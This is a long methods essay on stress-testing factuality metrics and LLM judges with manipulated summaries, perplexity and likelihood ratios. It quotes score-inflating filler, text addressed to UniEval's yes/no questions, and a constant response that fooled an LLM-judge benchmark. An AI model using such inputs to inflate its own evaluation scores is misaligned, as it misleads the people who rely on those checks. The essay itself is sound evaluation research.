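If developers claim that their metric works for whatever models write, a systematic failure on one simple edit refutes the claim, even if the edited texts are very rare. They can instead claim less by writing a scope statement that lists the kinds of source and output for which the scores are supposed to hold.

Developers can reasonably claim that a metric works only on some kinds of text, but they have to specify which kinds before they see the failures. If they exclude filler after someone publishes a result about filler, and negations after a result about negations, no experiment could count against the metric. Users then have to check that their texts are of the kinds covered, because a score for an excluded text can look like any other, as AlignScore's rating of the padded PlayStation summary did.

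A broad label such as "summaries in English" probably won't work as a boundary. Godbole and Jia tested five evaluators, including three from the MiniCheck series, on unedited outputs. GPT-4-turbo and one of the MiniCheck models had the same balanced accuracy on a set of dialogue summaries, but GPT-4-turbo underestimated the systems' remaining room for improvement by 12.3 points, and the MiniCheck model overestimated it by 11.2. The same evaluator could also be too strict on one dataset and too lenient on another. Godbole and Jia conclude that nobody can know in advance whether an evaluator will give reliable system-level scores on a new dataset, and they advise users to compare it with human labels first. This is a problem for using a metric on new tasks without adjustment, even when no one has manipulated the outputs.

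### Three conclusions from one experiment

If filler raises a metric's scores, someone might conclude that people can game the metric, that it relies on shallow cues when scoring ordinary outputs, or that its rankings of real systems are wrong. Ramprasad and Wallace assert that most of the metrics are gameable, are more guarded about shallow cues, and mention leaderboards as a possible concern. They don't separate the three conclusions this way, but doing so helps because each needs different evidence and the out-of-distribution objection doesn't affect them equally.

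People can game a metric if an easy edit reliably raises its scores without improving the summaries. It doesn't matter that nobody else writes such texts, because the person gaming the metric chooses them. The size of the effect does matter, and here it was large. For several metrics, adding or substituting a fixed phrase raised scores by at least as much as replacing a small summarising model with a much larger one. The objection now supports little more than a practical suggestion, which is that users reject strange outputs before scoring. If they can recognise those outputs, the edit will stop working for as long as the filter catches it.

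The claim about shallow cues is harder to establish, because it concerns how the metric reaches its scores on texts that nobody altered. Ramprasad and Wallace first trained a small neural network on simple features, such as how many word pairs and names a summary shares with its source and how much shorter it is. The network predicted human labels about as well as QuestEval, SummaC-Conv and UniEval did, though not as well as AlignScore, MiniCheck or ChatGPT-DA. When they trained it to predict the metrics' scores instead, its predictions had a moderate to strong rank correlation with the actual scores. They say this shows only that the metrics may rely on such features. A metric that checked every fact would also tend to give higher scores to summaries that share words with the source, because those summaries tend to be more accurate.

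*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains why ordinary data can't settle the matter. In its toy example, an object's position in the training images correlates with its category. A network trained on these images could learn to use either shape or position, and the images don't show which one its makers intended. On test images where position no longer predicts the category, the network does no better than guessing, which shows that it had learned position.

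An experiment that separates a cue from the property it stands in for has to use examples that have one without the other. Such examples are unusual by design, so being out of distribution doesn't in itself make them a poor test. The objection is valid when the edit also makes the text strange in other ways, since the score may then change for reasons unrelated to how the metric treats ordinary summaries.

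### The same dispute about deleted pixels and words

Researchers who study explanations of neural networks have argued about this for years. A feature-importance method estimates how much each pixel or word contributed to a classifier's decision. Researchers often test such a method by deleting the features it ranks highest and checking whether the classifier gets worse. But an image with most of its pixels missing is unlike anything the classifier saw in training.

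Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much unfamiliar inputs lower a classifier's accuracy. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each image with a constant value, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. New copies of the classifier trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels still held most of the necessary information, and the original classifier had failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

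They also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and deleted features in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made a bad importance ranking look good. When they retrained, accuracy held until all the useless features were gone. They conclude that without retraining we can't tell whether performance fell because information was missing or because the inputs were unfamiliar.

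Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, disagree with part of this. They argue that, for one particular trained model, replacing the features is unambiguously what changed the prediction. A model trained on altered inputs might have predicted something else, but it would be a different model.

Hase and colleagues have another reason to worry about unfamiliar inputs. People expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data, but when the training data contain nothing like the altered input, the model's response depends heavily on things such as its random starting weights. In their example, a model is trained to classify single words as positive or negative, and a researcher tries to explain its decisions by replacing each word with a placeholder that never appeared in training.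 The model has learned nothing about the placeholder, so the explanation depends largely on chance. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned" because they convey something other than what people take them to convey.

As a remedy, they added a second copy of every training example with most of its words removed, keeping the same label. Accuracy on ordinary test data fell by an average of only 0.7 points across six datasets, while accuracy on inputs with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points.

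Neither paper is about factuality metrics, but both arguments apply to them. Hase and colleagues' point about a single trained model supports the claim that people can game a metric. Users of AlignScore have the version its developers released, so if adding a sentence to the end of a summary raises its score, they have a problem, even though a version trained on padded summaries might have behaved better. The out-of-distribution objection is also a weaker defence of a metric than of an image classifier, because a padded summary still has a correct score, whereas it is often unclear what a classifier should do with an image that is nine-tenths blank.

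The worry about accidents applies to the claim about shallow cues. If the training data had nothing like the filler, the higher score might come from the metric's random starting weights and be little evidence of how it scores normal summaries. But the phrases came from ordinary summaries that the metrics had scored highly, and they raised scores on four metrics with different training data, while generic filler lowered them. If the starting weights were responsible, we would expect a more mixed pattern. The agreement between metrics is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because Ramprasad and Wallace pooled the metrics' results when choosing phrases. A more direct test would be to train several copies of one metric from different random starting weights and see whether the same filler raises scores on all of them.

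Godbole and Jia didn't edit the texts, so their evidence about cues isn't open to the objection that the texts were artificial. They grouped claims by the share of word pairs that also appear in the source. For summaries and long answers, the evaluators caught only about half of the unsupported claims in the groups with the most overlap, and were more likely to reject supported claims that used different wording from the source. This doesn't prove that overlap causes the mistakes, because heavily copied claims may contain subtler errors that make them harder to judge.

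### From inflated scores to wrong rankings

A metric can be easy to game and still rank current systems correctly. Suppose a filler phrase raises a summary's score by $\delta$ on average. Let $q_A$ be the average score that system A would get without filler, and $p_A$ the share of its summaries that contain filler. Its measured average is then

$$\bar{F}_A = q_A + \delta p_A,$$

and likewise for system B. If A is really better, so that $q_A > q_B$, the metric will put B ahead only when

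$$\delta\,(p_B - p_A) > q_A - q_B.$$

Suppose $\delta = 0.15$, roughly the upper end of what Ramprasad and Wallace found for appended phrases, and the true difference between the systems is 0.03. B overtakes A only if the share of its summaries with filler is more than 20 percentage points higher than A's. If both systems use filler equally often, or not at all, the ranking doesn't change, however large $\delta$ is.

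The out-of-distribution objection is strongest here. As with average accuracy, a manipulation experiment doesn't measure the frequencies, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are both zero for a phrase that no current system writes. Under the same formula, common features of style are a bigger concern. For example, a metric that marks down heavy paraphrasing will be unfair to a system that paraphrases more than its rivals, and systems do differ in how much they paraphrase.

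Godbole and Jia found some evidence of uneven treatment in ordinary outputs. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4-turbo's estimate of the room for improvement was off by 7.3 points for small models and by only 0.8 points for large ones. When comparing two systems, GPT-4-turbo was wrong on 26 per cent of pairs and the best MiniCheck model on 20 per cent. These errors include every pair with a significant difference according to the evaluator but not the human labels, or the reverse. No evaluator ever found one system significantly better when the other was significantly better according to the human labels. This is only mildly reassuring, because the datasets cover six systems at most, with few examples of each.

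How much rankings matter also depends on the use. *Can We Trust the Judges?* reports that TRUE, a 2022 study of factuality metrics, rejected judging metrics by how well they agree with people about whole systems. A hospital that uses a metric to decide which summaries a doctor should check needs correct scores for individual summaries, and a perfect ranking of summarising models wouldn't help it. A leaderboard can be accurate despite many wrong scores, provided that they don't favour one system over another.

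## Making a manipulated output whose correct score is known

Every manipulation experiment relies on a claim about how the edit should change the correct score. If that claim is wrong, a strange score is weak evidence about the metric. The claim is much easier to defend for a corrected date than for a filler phrase. The experimenter also knows roughly what the correct score is for a few outputs, such as a word-for-word copy of the source, which is fully consistent with it, or a summary of an unrelated article, which has almost no support in the source.

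### Damaged text should score lower

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, test metrics with a simple protocol. They start with human-written texts, such as reference summaries of news articles, assuming these contain fewer errors than machine output. They score this "gold" set, damage every text in it in the same way, and score it again with the sources unchanged. A metric fails if the damaged set doesn't get a lower score. The damage includes cutting off the end, negating sentences, switching names, and replacing the text with strings of frequent phrases. For many kinds of damage, they also vary the amount and expect the score to fall as it increases.

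To compare the amount of damage across different kinds, He et al. count the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the original into the damaged version, and divide by the original's length. They call this noise ratio a crude proxy. It is very crude for factual consistency, since adding "not" to a sentence is a tiny edit that can reverse its meaning.

In one test of UniEval, they replaced each summary with text that answers the metric's yes/no questions: "Answer: Yes, this is a really coherent and consistent summary", followed by a sentence claiming relevance. This text summarises nothing, yet its average consistency score was 0.857, against 0.859 for the real summaries. Without the sentence about relevance, it scored 0.885. Even a version that began with "No" and was worded to deny coherence and consistency scored 0.611.

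UniEval's consistency score passes the protocol's rule on the first of these texts, because the text scores 0.857 and the real summaries score 0.859. He et al. therefore list only UniEval's relevance and overall scores as affected. But a difference of 0.002 is too small to be useful for telling real summaries from worthless text, so experimenters should report how far the score moved as well as the direction.

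Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021), in *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, examined 140 claims that FactCC, one of the six checkers they tested, had misjudged, and wrote rules to recreate four of the causes. The rules replace a word with its opposite, change a number or date, replace a name, or cut out a clause or prepositional phrase. Replacing a word with its opposite should make a claim unsupported, while cutting out a clause or phrase should leave it supported. Changing a number, date or name can have either effect. For instance, changing "in October 2002" to "before May 2003" leaves the claim supported.

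On one set of human-labelled claims, FactCC's accuracy fell from 86 to 13 per cent after the rules replaced words with their opposites. On reference summaries, however, the same edit raised its accuracy from 41 to 63 per cent. FactCC tended to reject heavily reworded claims even when the source supported them, and after this edit rejection was the correct answer for every claim, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored 100 per cent. A test therefore needs both edits that keep claims supported and edits that make them unsupported.

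Chen and colleagues also trained FactCC on a sample of its original data, once with 34,912 altered examples added and once without. On the same human-labelled set, the added examples raised accuracy on the opposites from 9 to 80 per cent and left accuracy on unaltered claims at 88 per cent. This fits the out-of-distribution objection's explanation of the errors, since the model could handle these edits once its training included some, but the original FactCC was still wrong about the claims.

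A series of increasingly damaged versions gives more information than a single pair. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues built such series of answers to questions in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*. A language model paraphrases a correct answer and then writes four more versions, each of which keeps the earlier errors and adds new ones. In a series about American independence, the day changes first, then the year, and by the last version the colonies are leaving Spanish rule. Each version should score lower than the one before it, so the experiment doesn't require an exact correct score for each.

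RAGAS splits an answer into separate claims and checks them against a reference answer. Across 500 answers, its scores followed the intended order closely, with a rank correlation of −0.95, where −1 would be perfect. The correlations for six LLM judges, which scored answers without splitting them, ranged from −0.70 to −0.86.

### Corrections set against benign edits

Ramprasad and Wallace needed pairs in which the score should rise and pairs in which it should stay the same. They tested QuestEval, SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck and ChatGPT-DA (run on GPT-4). The results below are from the November 2025 version of their paper.

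The experiment began with summaries from the GenAudit dataset in which annotators had found errors. The dataset pairs each summary with a version that people corrected with as few changes as possible, which should score higher. GPT-4 then rewrote the uncorrected summaries in ways that should preserve their content, including the errors. It paraphrased them, simplified them, replaced words with synonyms, reduced the variety of vocabulary, reordered sentences, and rephrased statements using negation. In a further edit, it added an irrelevant sentence from the source.

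The benign edits would mean little without the corrections, because a program that returned 0.5 for every summary would pass every benign-edit test. The corrections also provide a scale for each metric. A rise of 0.1 may be large for a metric whose scores are bunched together and small for one whose scores are spread out, but for any metric we can compare the change from a benign edit with the change from fixing the errors.

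Corrections raised the scores of MiniCheck, AlignScore and ChatGPT-DA the most. UniEval's rose less, and QuestEval's didn't change on average. Ramprasad and Wallace report a small rise for SummaC-Conv in one place and no rise in another. Benign edits affected SummaC-Conv and UniEval more than corrections did. Negation lowered scores on every metric, especially MiniCheck, UniEval and ChatGPT-DA, although ChatGPT-DA was fairly steady under the other edits.

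These figures are average changes, so increases and decreases can cancel out. If paraphrasing raised half of a metric's scores by 0.2 and lowered the other half by 0.2, the average change would be zero, and the metric would look stable when it wasn't. Reporting the average absolute change would reveal this.

For most metrics, the added source sentence raised scores by about as much as the corrections did, or more, with the biggest rises for QuestEval and SummaC-Conv. Ramprasad and Wallace think it probably shouldn't raise the score, because it leaves the existing errors in place, but that depends on what the score means. Scialom and colleagues describe the consistency ratings in SummEval as the proportion of a summary's facts that match facts in the source. By that definition, adding a supported fact to a flawed summary should raise its score. If one unsupported claim makes the whole summary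 inconsistent, the score shouldn't change. So an experimenter has to choose a definition before calling this edit benign.

### Phrases taken from high-scoring summaries

After finding that harmless changes could move the scores, Ramprasad and Wallace looked for text that would raise them. They pooled the characteristic word pairs from each metric's top-scoring summaries and kept the top 100. They combined "the document" and "document discusses" into the fragment "The document discusses". They also wrote a sentence stating that the summary agrees with the document. They tested each phrase in place of the summary and at the end of it.

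SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck scored the phrases alone more than 0.2 points higher on average than the real summaries. Appending the phrases raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the errors had. QuestEval and ChatGPT-DA didn't give the phrases higher scores, and when Ramprasad and Wallace had ChatGPT-DA explain its ratings, it sometimes identified the added phrase as misleading.

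They also compared these gains with those from better summarisers, using 115 pairs of documents and summaries where they knew which model had written each summary. Phrases on their own raised scores by three to eight times as much as moving from small models such as Llama-7B to large ones such as GPT-4, mainly on the entailment-based and specially trained metrics. The ratio is high partly because the larger models gained little. On SummaC-Conv, for example, the phrases raised scores by nearly 0.2 points, but scores barely differed between the models.

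Any extra text might raise a score, so the experiment needed neutral fillers as controls. One was a platitude, "understanding complex topics requires a multifaceted approach", which lowered scores on every metric, so length alone can't explain a rise. Another filler stated that the summary reflects one possible understanding and that interpretations may differ. It raised MiniCheck and UniEval scores about as much as the mined phrases did, but lowered SummaC-Conv and AlignScore scores. A sentence that refers to the summary may be enough to raise MiniCheck and UniEval scores, while SummaC-Conv and AlignScore seem to respond to more specific wording.

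The wording of the asserting sentence also varied between metrics. The sentence for SummaC-Conv and AlignScore was "The summary entails the information the document discusses", while the version for QuestEval and ChatGPT-DA had "is consistent with" instead of "entails". The wording could therefore explain some of the difference between the metrics whose scores rose and those whose scores didn't. Running every version on every metric would remove this doubt with little extra work.

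### What a filler phrase should score

"The document discusses" contains no claim, and there are at least two defensible ways to score it. We could leave it out of the calculation, so it would have no score of its own and shouldn't affect the score of a summary it follows. Or we could count it as supported, because it contains nothing the source doesn't support. It should then get a perfect score alone, and adding it to a summary should raise any score defined as the share of supported sentences.

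The asserting sentences do make a claim. Read literally, "The summary entails the information the document discusses" means that everything in the document follows from the summary, which is false of nearly every summary because summaries leave things out. The version with "is consistent with" is false whenever it follows a summary that contains an error. A news article also can't support a statement about a summary written later. On this reading, appending the sentence should lower the score, and ChatGPT-DA's lower score may have been correct.

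A strict metric, which requires the source to support every claim, shouldn't give a higher score under any of these readings. A metric that reports the share of supported sentences should give a higher score only if the filler counts as supported. The score increases in the experiment are therefore clear errors under some definitions and correct under one.

An experimenter can reduce this uncertainty by having annotators score the phrase alone, the original summary and the padded summary, using the same instructions as the people who labelled the validation data. Ramprasad and Wallace suspect that human raters might accept the neutral phrases as consistent but would still notice the deeper errors in the summary. If so, the human scores for padded summaries would stay low while the metric's scores rose, and the comparison wouldn't depend on a theory of how a fragment should be scored.

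### How much of the rise comes from averaging

Suppose a metric scores each sentence separately and averages the results. If a summary has $N$ sentences with an average score of $m$, and we add a filler that scores $f$, the summary's score changes by

$$\frac{Nm+f}{N+1}-m=\frac{f-m}{N+1}.$$

The score rises whenever the filler scores higher than the summary's average, even if the scores of the original sentences stay the same. Ramprasad and Wallace give four hand-picked examples, with scores for the summary, the filler phrase and the two together. Each original summary is one sentence long, so under the formula, the combined score should be the simple average of the other two. The last column shows the score the original sentence would need in the padded version for the average to match the reported result.

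| Metric | Summary alone | Phrase alone | Average | Reported for both together | Score the original sentence would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.735 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.625 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

UniEval's result is what Zhong and colleagues' averaging of sentence scores predicts, so the original sentence apparently kept its score. The strange score is the 0.99 that the model gave the phrase on its own, which UniEval then averaged into the overall score.

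The test by He and colleagues allows a rough check on more than one text. UniEval gave reference summaries of the wrong articles an average consistency score of 0.044, which is about right. The same summaries scored 0.348 when they were preceded by the two-sentence text claiming coherence, consistency and relevance. That text scored 0.857 on its own, and a typical reference summary in this dataset has three sentences. Averaging two sentences at 0.857 with three at 0.044 gives 0.37, so averaging can explain the whole rise.

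The match for MiniCheck is more puzzling, because *MiniCheck* describes a system that checks one sentence at a time and gives no rule for averaging several. When the paper breaks a claim into separate facts, it counts the claim as supported only if every fact is. By that rule, the false statement about water would still fail after someone added "The document discusses". Ramprasad and Wallace's code may have split the text and averaged the two scores, in which case this example mostly reveals a problem with the averaging. Or MiniCheck may have scored both parts as one claim and returned 0.49 by coincidence. That would be a much worse fault in MiniCheck, since three empty words would have raised a false claim's score about a hundredfold. Scoring the padded text both as a whole and in parts would show which happened.

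AlignScore's result exceeds the average by 0.13. AlignScore and the Russian version described in *Adapting AlignScore Mertic for Factual Consistency Evaluation of Text in Russian* (2025) both score sentences separately before averaging, so adding a second sentence shouldn't change the PlayStation sentence's score. But in the published example, the padded version has a full stop that the original summary lacks. That could have raised the score from 0.33 to 0.59, since Wang and colleagues changed an AlignScore rating by much more when they removed a comma. Or the program may have failed to separate the two sentences. Scoring the original summary with a full stop would quickly test whether the punctuation was responsible.

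Punctuation can't explain the SummaC-Conv result, because the original sentence ends with a full stop in both versions. The plain average that Laban and colleagues describe would give 0.625. But the program may average raw sentence values first and then convert the result to a score between 0 and 1, in which case the natural calculation uses log-odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. Averaging the log-odds of 0.26 and 0.99 and converting back gives 0.855, close to the reported 0.85. This explanation is a conjecture, and a single match could be luck, but anyone with the released code can test it.

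Even where the simple average doesn't explain the whole rise in rating, it explains most of it. Averaging accounts for 0.30 of AlignScore's 0.43 rise and 0.365 of SummaC-Conv's 0.59 rise.

The average results across all the summaries are consistent with this. For a one-sentence summary, the formula predicts that appending a phrase will have half the effect of substituting it. The reported effects were 0.1 to 0.15 for appending and more than 0.2 for substituting, which fits if most of the summaries were very short. For a three-sentence summary, appending should have a quarter of the effect of substituting. Breaking the results down by number of sentences would therefore show how much of the rise averaging does not explain.

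This limits what the out-of-distribution objection can explain. An objector can dismiss the 0.98 score for "The document discusses" as an accident of unfamiliar input, but unfamiliarity doesn't explain why a high-scoring sentence makes up for a bad one, since an ordinary sentence copied from the source has the same effect. If the metric simply averages, a critic also can't count its high score for the phrase alone and its higher score for the padded summary as two separate failures, because the second follows from the first by arithmetic.

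Two more edits would help separate these causes. Appending a supported sentence from the source shows how much an ordinary sentence raises the score. Repeating the whole summary makes the text odd but doesn't change the average of its sentence scores, so any change in the overall score must come from something else, such as how the program splits or reads the text.

### Metrics that hardly moved

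QuestEval combines its two sets of questions differently. *QFS-Composer* (2026) explains that it weights questions generated from the source by their importance, and a summary loses points if the important ones can't be answered from it. Filler at the end of a summary answers none of these questions, so this half of the score should stay the same. The other half may fall a little, because the filler leads to questions about words like "document" that have no useful answer in the source. Ramprasad and Wallace's analysis found noisy questions of this kind.

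QuestEval combines the consistency and coverage parts with a harmonic mean, which can then hide a change in one of them. For example, a summary with a consistency part of 0.8 and a coverage part of 0.3 gets an overall score of 0.436. If filler lowers the consistency part by 0.1, to 0.7, the overall score falls by only 0.016, to 0.42.

A stable QuestEval score is harder to explain when a phrase replaces the entire summary. "The document discusses" can answer almost no questions about an article, so the coverage part of the score should collapse and lower the total. Ramprasad and Wallace describe QuestEval as mostly unaffected by their manipulations. If that holds for the phrases on their own, the small change in score is a fault in the metric. This fault and QuestEval's lack of response to corrections suggest that it wasn't measuring much on these summaries.

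ChatGPT-DA passed more of the tests, but a judge can avoid rewarding filler without consulting the source. Ramprasad and Wallace had GPT rate summaries for factual accuracy without seeing the source, then compared these ratings with its usual ones. The two distributions were similar overall, though access to the source lowered more of the middling ratings for summaries written to answer a query and raised more ratings for dialogue summaries. Individual summaries could still have received different scores, and the instructions also differed. A better control would keep the instructions fixed and give the judge the wrong source. If a summary scores just as well with an unrelated article, its score comes from the model's own knowledge or the style of the text.

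### When the edit is at fault

Some apparent failures come from the edit. The table lists common ones, with a check that would catch each.

| What goes wrong | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A rewrite changes a fact | "Most patients" becomes "all patients" in a paraphrase | Annotators who can't see the scores compare both versions with the source |
| An edit meant to add an error misses the main fact | In Gharsallah and colleagues' data, an altered answer about who breaks a tie in the US Senate kept its meaning | Annotators confirm that the main claim has changed |
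| The altered text contradicts itself | The declaration moves to 5 August, but a vote "two days earlier" stays on 2 July | Change linked details together, and see whether the score drops even without the source |
| A cut removes a condition | "The drug works if patients take it early" becomes "The drug works" | Protect conditions and attributions from cutting |
| Punctuation changes along with the wording | The padded PlayStation summary gains a full stop | Score a version in which only the punctuation changes |
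| Extra text changes the average | Any high-scoring sentence added to a weak summary | Score the parts separately and compare the total with their average |
| The experimenter picks a phrase and tests it on the same summaries | A phrase works because of a quirk of that set | Choose phrases on one set of documents and test them on another |

Rewrites by a language model need the most checking, because the model can introduce unplanned errors. Ramprasad and Wallace acknowledge that GPT-4 may have introduced real inconsistencies into some of their benign edits, though they believe this was rare. Even rare errors matter when the measured effect is small. If 5 per cent of the paraphrases contain a new error, and a good metric lowers its score by 0.6 for each of those, the average score will fall by 0.03. An experimenter might mistake this fall for a flaw in the metric, when the metric had correctly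 penalised the new errors. The added errors could not, however, explain a rise in the average score.

Edits made by written rules are more predictable than those made by a language model, but they still need checking. Chen and colleagues left synonyms out of their tests because swapping a word for a supposed synonym can introduce a factual error and make the correct label ambiguous. Ramprasad and Wallace did use synonym replacement, so their results for that edit need more caution than those for reordered sentences. Cutting clauses is also risky, since Chen and colleagues assume that a missing clause never affects consistency.

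People checked 50 altered claims for each type of edit. About 85 per cent were grammatical, and more than 90 per cent had the right label. If 45 of the 50 labels are right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 96 per cent. That is good enough to support a finding that accuracy fell from 86 to 13 per cent, but not one that it fell by three points. The out-of-distribution objection also applies to the ungrammatical claims, because a checker might reject them for their bad grammar. Reporting the results for grammatical claims separately would deal with that.

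The question annotators are asked also matters. Gharsallah and colleagues had two people compare answers altered by their program with answers altered by an expert, without knowing which was which. Neither version clearly won in 85 per cent of all pairs, which suggests that the program edits about as well as a person. But when paraphrases were excluded, the two evaluators chose the same option for only 41 of the remaining 80 pairs, and their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.113). Their instructions also didn't say whether to reject an edit that left the main fact intact, so an evaluator could find two edits equally good when neither had changed the fact that the test depends on. For a factuality metric, it is better to show annotators the source with one version at a time and ask which of that version's claims the source supports. The experimenter can then use the answers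 to label each version and drop the pairs in which the labels didn't change as intended.

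## Measuring how unusual the manipulated outputs are

The out-of-distribution objection includes the empirical claim that the altered summaries are unlike the texts in some reference distribution. Anyone with a language model and a collection of ordinary summaries can test this. Ramprasad and Wallace discuss the objection without reporting such a test, so their readers can't tell whether the padded summaries are slightly odd or extremely odd. The main difficulty is that a text can look ordinary on one measure of oddness and very strange on another.

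### Perplexity and threshold filters

The most common measure is perplexity. A language model goes through a text token by token and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For an output $y$ with $T$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL}(y)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right).$$

If four tokens get probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25, the perplexity is about 4.5, as if the model had been choosing between four or five equally likely tokens each time. A higher value means the text is less expected. The experimenter can also put the source in front of the output, so that each token's probability also depends on the source. This conditional perplexity is closer to what a factuality metric measures, because the metric scores the source and output as a pair.

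A threshold filter treats any output whose perplexity is above a cutoff as out of distribution. Its designer chooses the cutoff using the perplexities of some reference summaries. If the cutoff is their 95th percentile, the filter will reject 5 per cent of them. To avoid relying on one cutoff, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen unusual text has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, the unusual texts tend to have lower perplexity than the ordinary ones.

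Dividing by $T$ matters because every extra token lowers a text's total probability. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used total probability to distinguish online newsgroup posts from film-review sentences. With the newsgroup posts as the reference texts, the AUROC was 0.008, so the reviews nearly always looked more ordinary than the posts. Length probably explains this, since the review sentences are short and the AUROC rose to 0.755 for full-length reviews. By the same measure, "The document discusses" would look very ordinary because it is only three words long.

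Averaging perplexity over a whole text can hide a short odd passage in a long ordinary one. If someone adds ten tokens of filler with a perplexity of 150 to a 60-token summary with a perplexity of 20, the perplexity of the whole is only about 27. It is better to report the perplexity of the added part as well, especially for metrics that score each sentence separately.

### Probable texts that nobody would write

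A low perplexity doesn't show that a text is ordinary. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, explain why with a model of single numbers. Suppose the model has learned perfectly that its training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The log density it gives to a number $x$ is

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{x^2}{2}.$$

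For data drawn from the model's own distribution, $x^2$ averages 1, so the average log density is about −1.42. For numbers from a much narrower distribution, with mean 0 and variance 0.01, $x^2$ averages 0.01 and the average log density is about −0.92. The narrower distribution scores higher because its numbers lie near the peak of the model's curve. A filter that rejected low densities would let nearly all of them through.

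Zhang and Wischik conclude that low density is a reasonable test for outliers, but not for whether data came from a different distribution. The out-of-distribution objection can mean that an altered summary is an outlier, or only that it came from a different process. High perplexity is some evidence for the first claim. The second is true of every altered summary, even a paraphrase.

He and colleagues found a similar effect in text. They collected the ten most frequent four-word sequences in a set of Wikipedia articles and strung them together at random into passages of 256 tokens. These passages are nonsense to a person, but GPT-2 gave them an average perplexity of about 4.5, compared with 25.6 for real paragraphs. With the 100 most frequent sequences, the perplexity was 18.2, still lower than for real text. The first word of each sequence was hard to predict, but the rest were easy and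 brought the average down.

Two other measures did better. Perplexity computed with RoBERTa, which predicts each word from the words on both sides, also rated the passages made from ten sequences as more probable than real text, but rated those made from 100 as less probable. The rate of repeated four-word sequences was 54 per cent for the passages made from ten sequences, 12 per cent for those made from 100, and 2 per cent for real paragraphs. He and colleagues ran similar tests on translation and summarisation metrics and found no such problem, perhaps because the random phrases matched the source poorly. Their result is a good reason to use conditional perplexity for summaries.

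The closest published test to the filler experiment used entailment data, the kind of data behind SummaC. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled for whether one follows from the other, and measured the perplexity of pairs that other researchers had altered. Adding "and true is true" to the second sentence gave an AUROC of 0.424. Adding the phrase five times to the first sentence gave an AUROC of only 0.196, because language models assign high probabilities to repetition. Both values are below 0.5, which means the altered pairs tended to have lower perplexity than the originals and so were more ordinary by this measure.

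However, a simple classifier based on word counts separated the same padded pairs from the originals almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000, though it had the advantage of training on examples of both. The padded texts therefore seem obviously out of distribution if judged by the classifier's result, but normal if judged by perplexity.

Low perplexity is also weak evidence that an output is good. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that giving the same uninformative response to every prompt achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 76.8 per cent on a benchmark scored by an LLM judge. The response's perplexity stayed below a threshold set at the highest value among a strong model's own outputs. That threshold was lenient because it had to accept all of those outputs, but a stricter one would have rejected some honest answers. Anyone who defends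 a judge by saying that such a response is out of distribution needs a different measure to show it.

### Likelihood ratios

Perplexity uses one model, fitted to the ordinary texts or to language in general. A likelihood ratio compares two:

$$\text{LR}(y) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(y)}{p_{\text{in}}(y)},$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ describes the reference texts and $p_{\text{out}}$ describes where the unusual texts come from. In the example with the two normal distributions, the narrow one is ten times as dense at zero as the wide one. The ratio therefore treats a value near zero as a sign of foreign data, even though zero is the most probable value under the model. Zhang and Wischik point to a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which proves that no other test misses fewer foreign items for the same rate of false alarms.

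A high ratio alone doesn't make it likely that a particular item is foreign, because the probability also depends on how common foreign items are. If one number in 1,000 comes from the narrow distribution, a ratio of ten raises the probability to only about 1 per cent.

The lemma assumes that we know both distributions, and we usually don't know $p_{\text{out}}$. But someone running a manipulation experiment made the altered texts, so they can train a classifier to separate altered summaries from originals, and its output will approximate the ratio. Near-perfect separation doesn't show that the edited texts are strange, though, because a classifier could also learn to separate summaries that write "2,000" from summaries that write "2000", and both forms are ordinary. It shows only that the edit left a recognisable mark, which is useful if we want to filter out the edited texts.

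A better choice for $p_{\text{out}}$ is a model of language in general. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) assumes that each input has a background part, which follows statistics common to all kinds of data, and a semantic part specific to the reference data. The method trains a second model on randomly corrupted inputs, so it learns only the background. Dividing the first model's probability by the second's cancels the background part. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues use a simpler pair, a pretrained language model and the same model after further training on the reference texts. On the test where total probability had an AUROC of 0.008, the ratio scored 1.000.

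For factuality metrics, the experimenter could train a model further on ordinary summaries and compare it with the original. A sentence such as "The summary entails the information the document discusses" is grammatical English but rare in summaries, so the ratio should be high even if the perplexity is not. This prediction might fail for very short texts such as "The document discusses". Zhang and colleagues found that the ratio didn't work well on brief questions to a chatbot, because a few words carry too little information.

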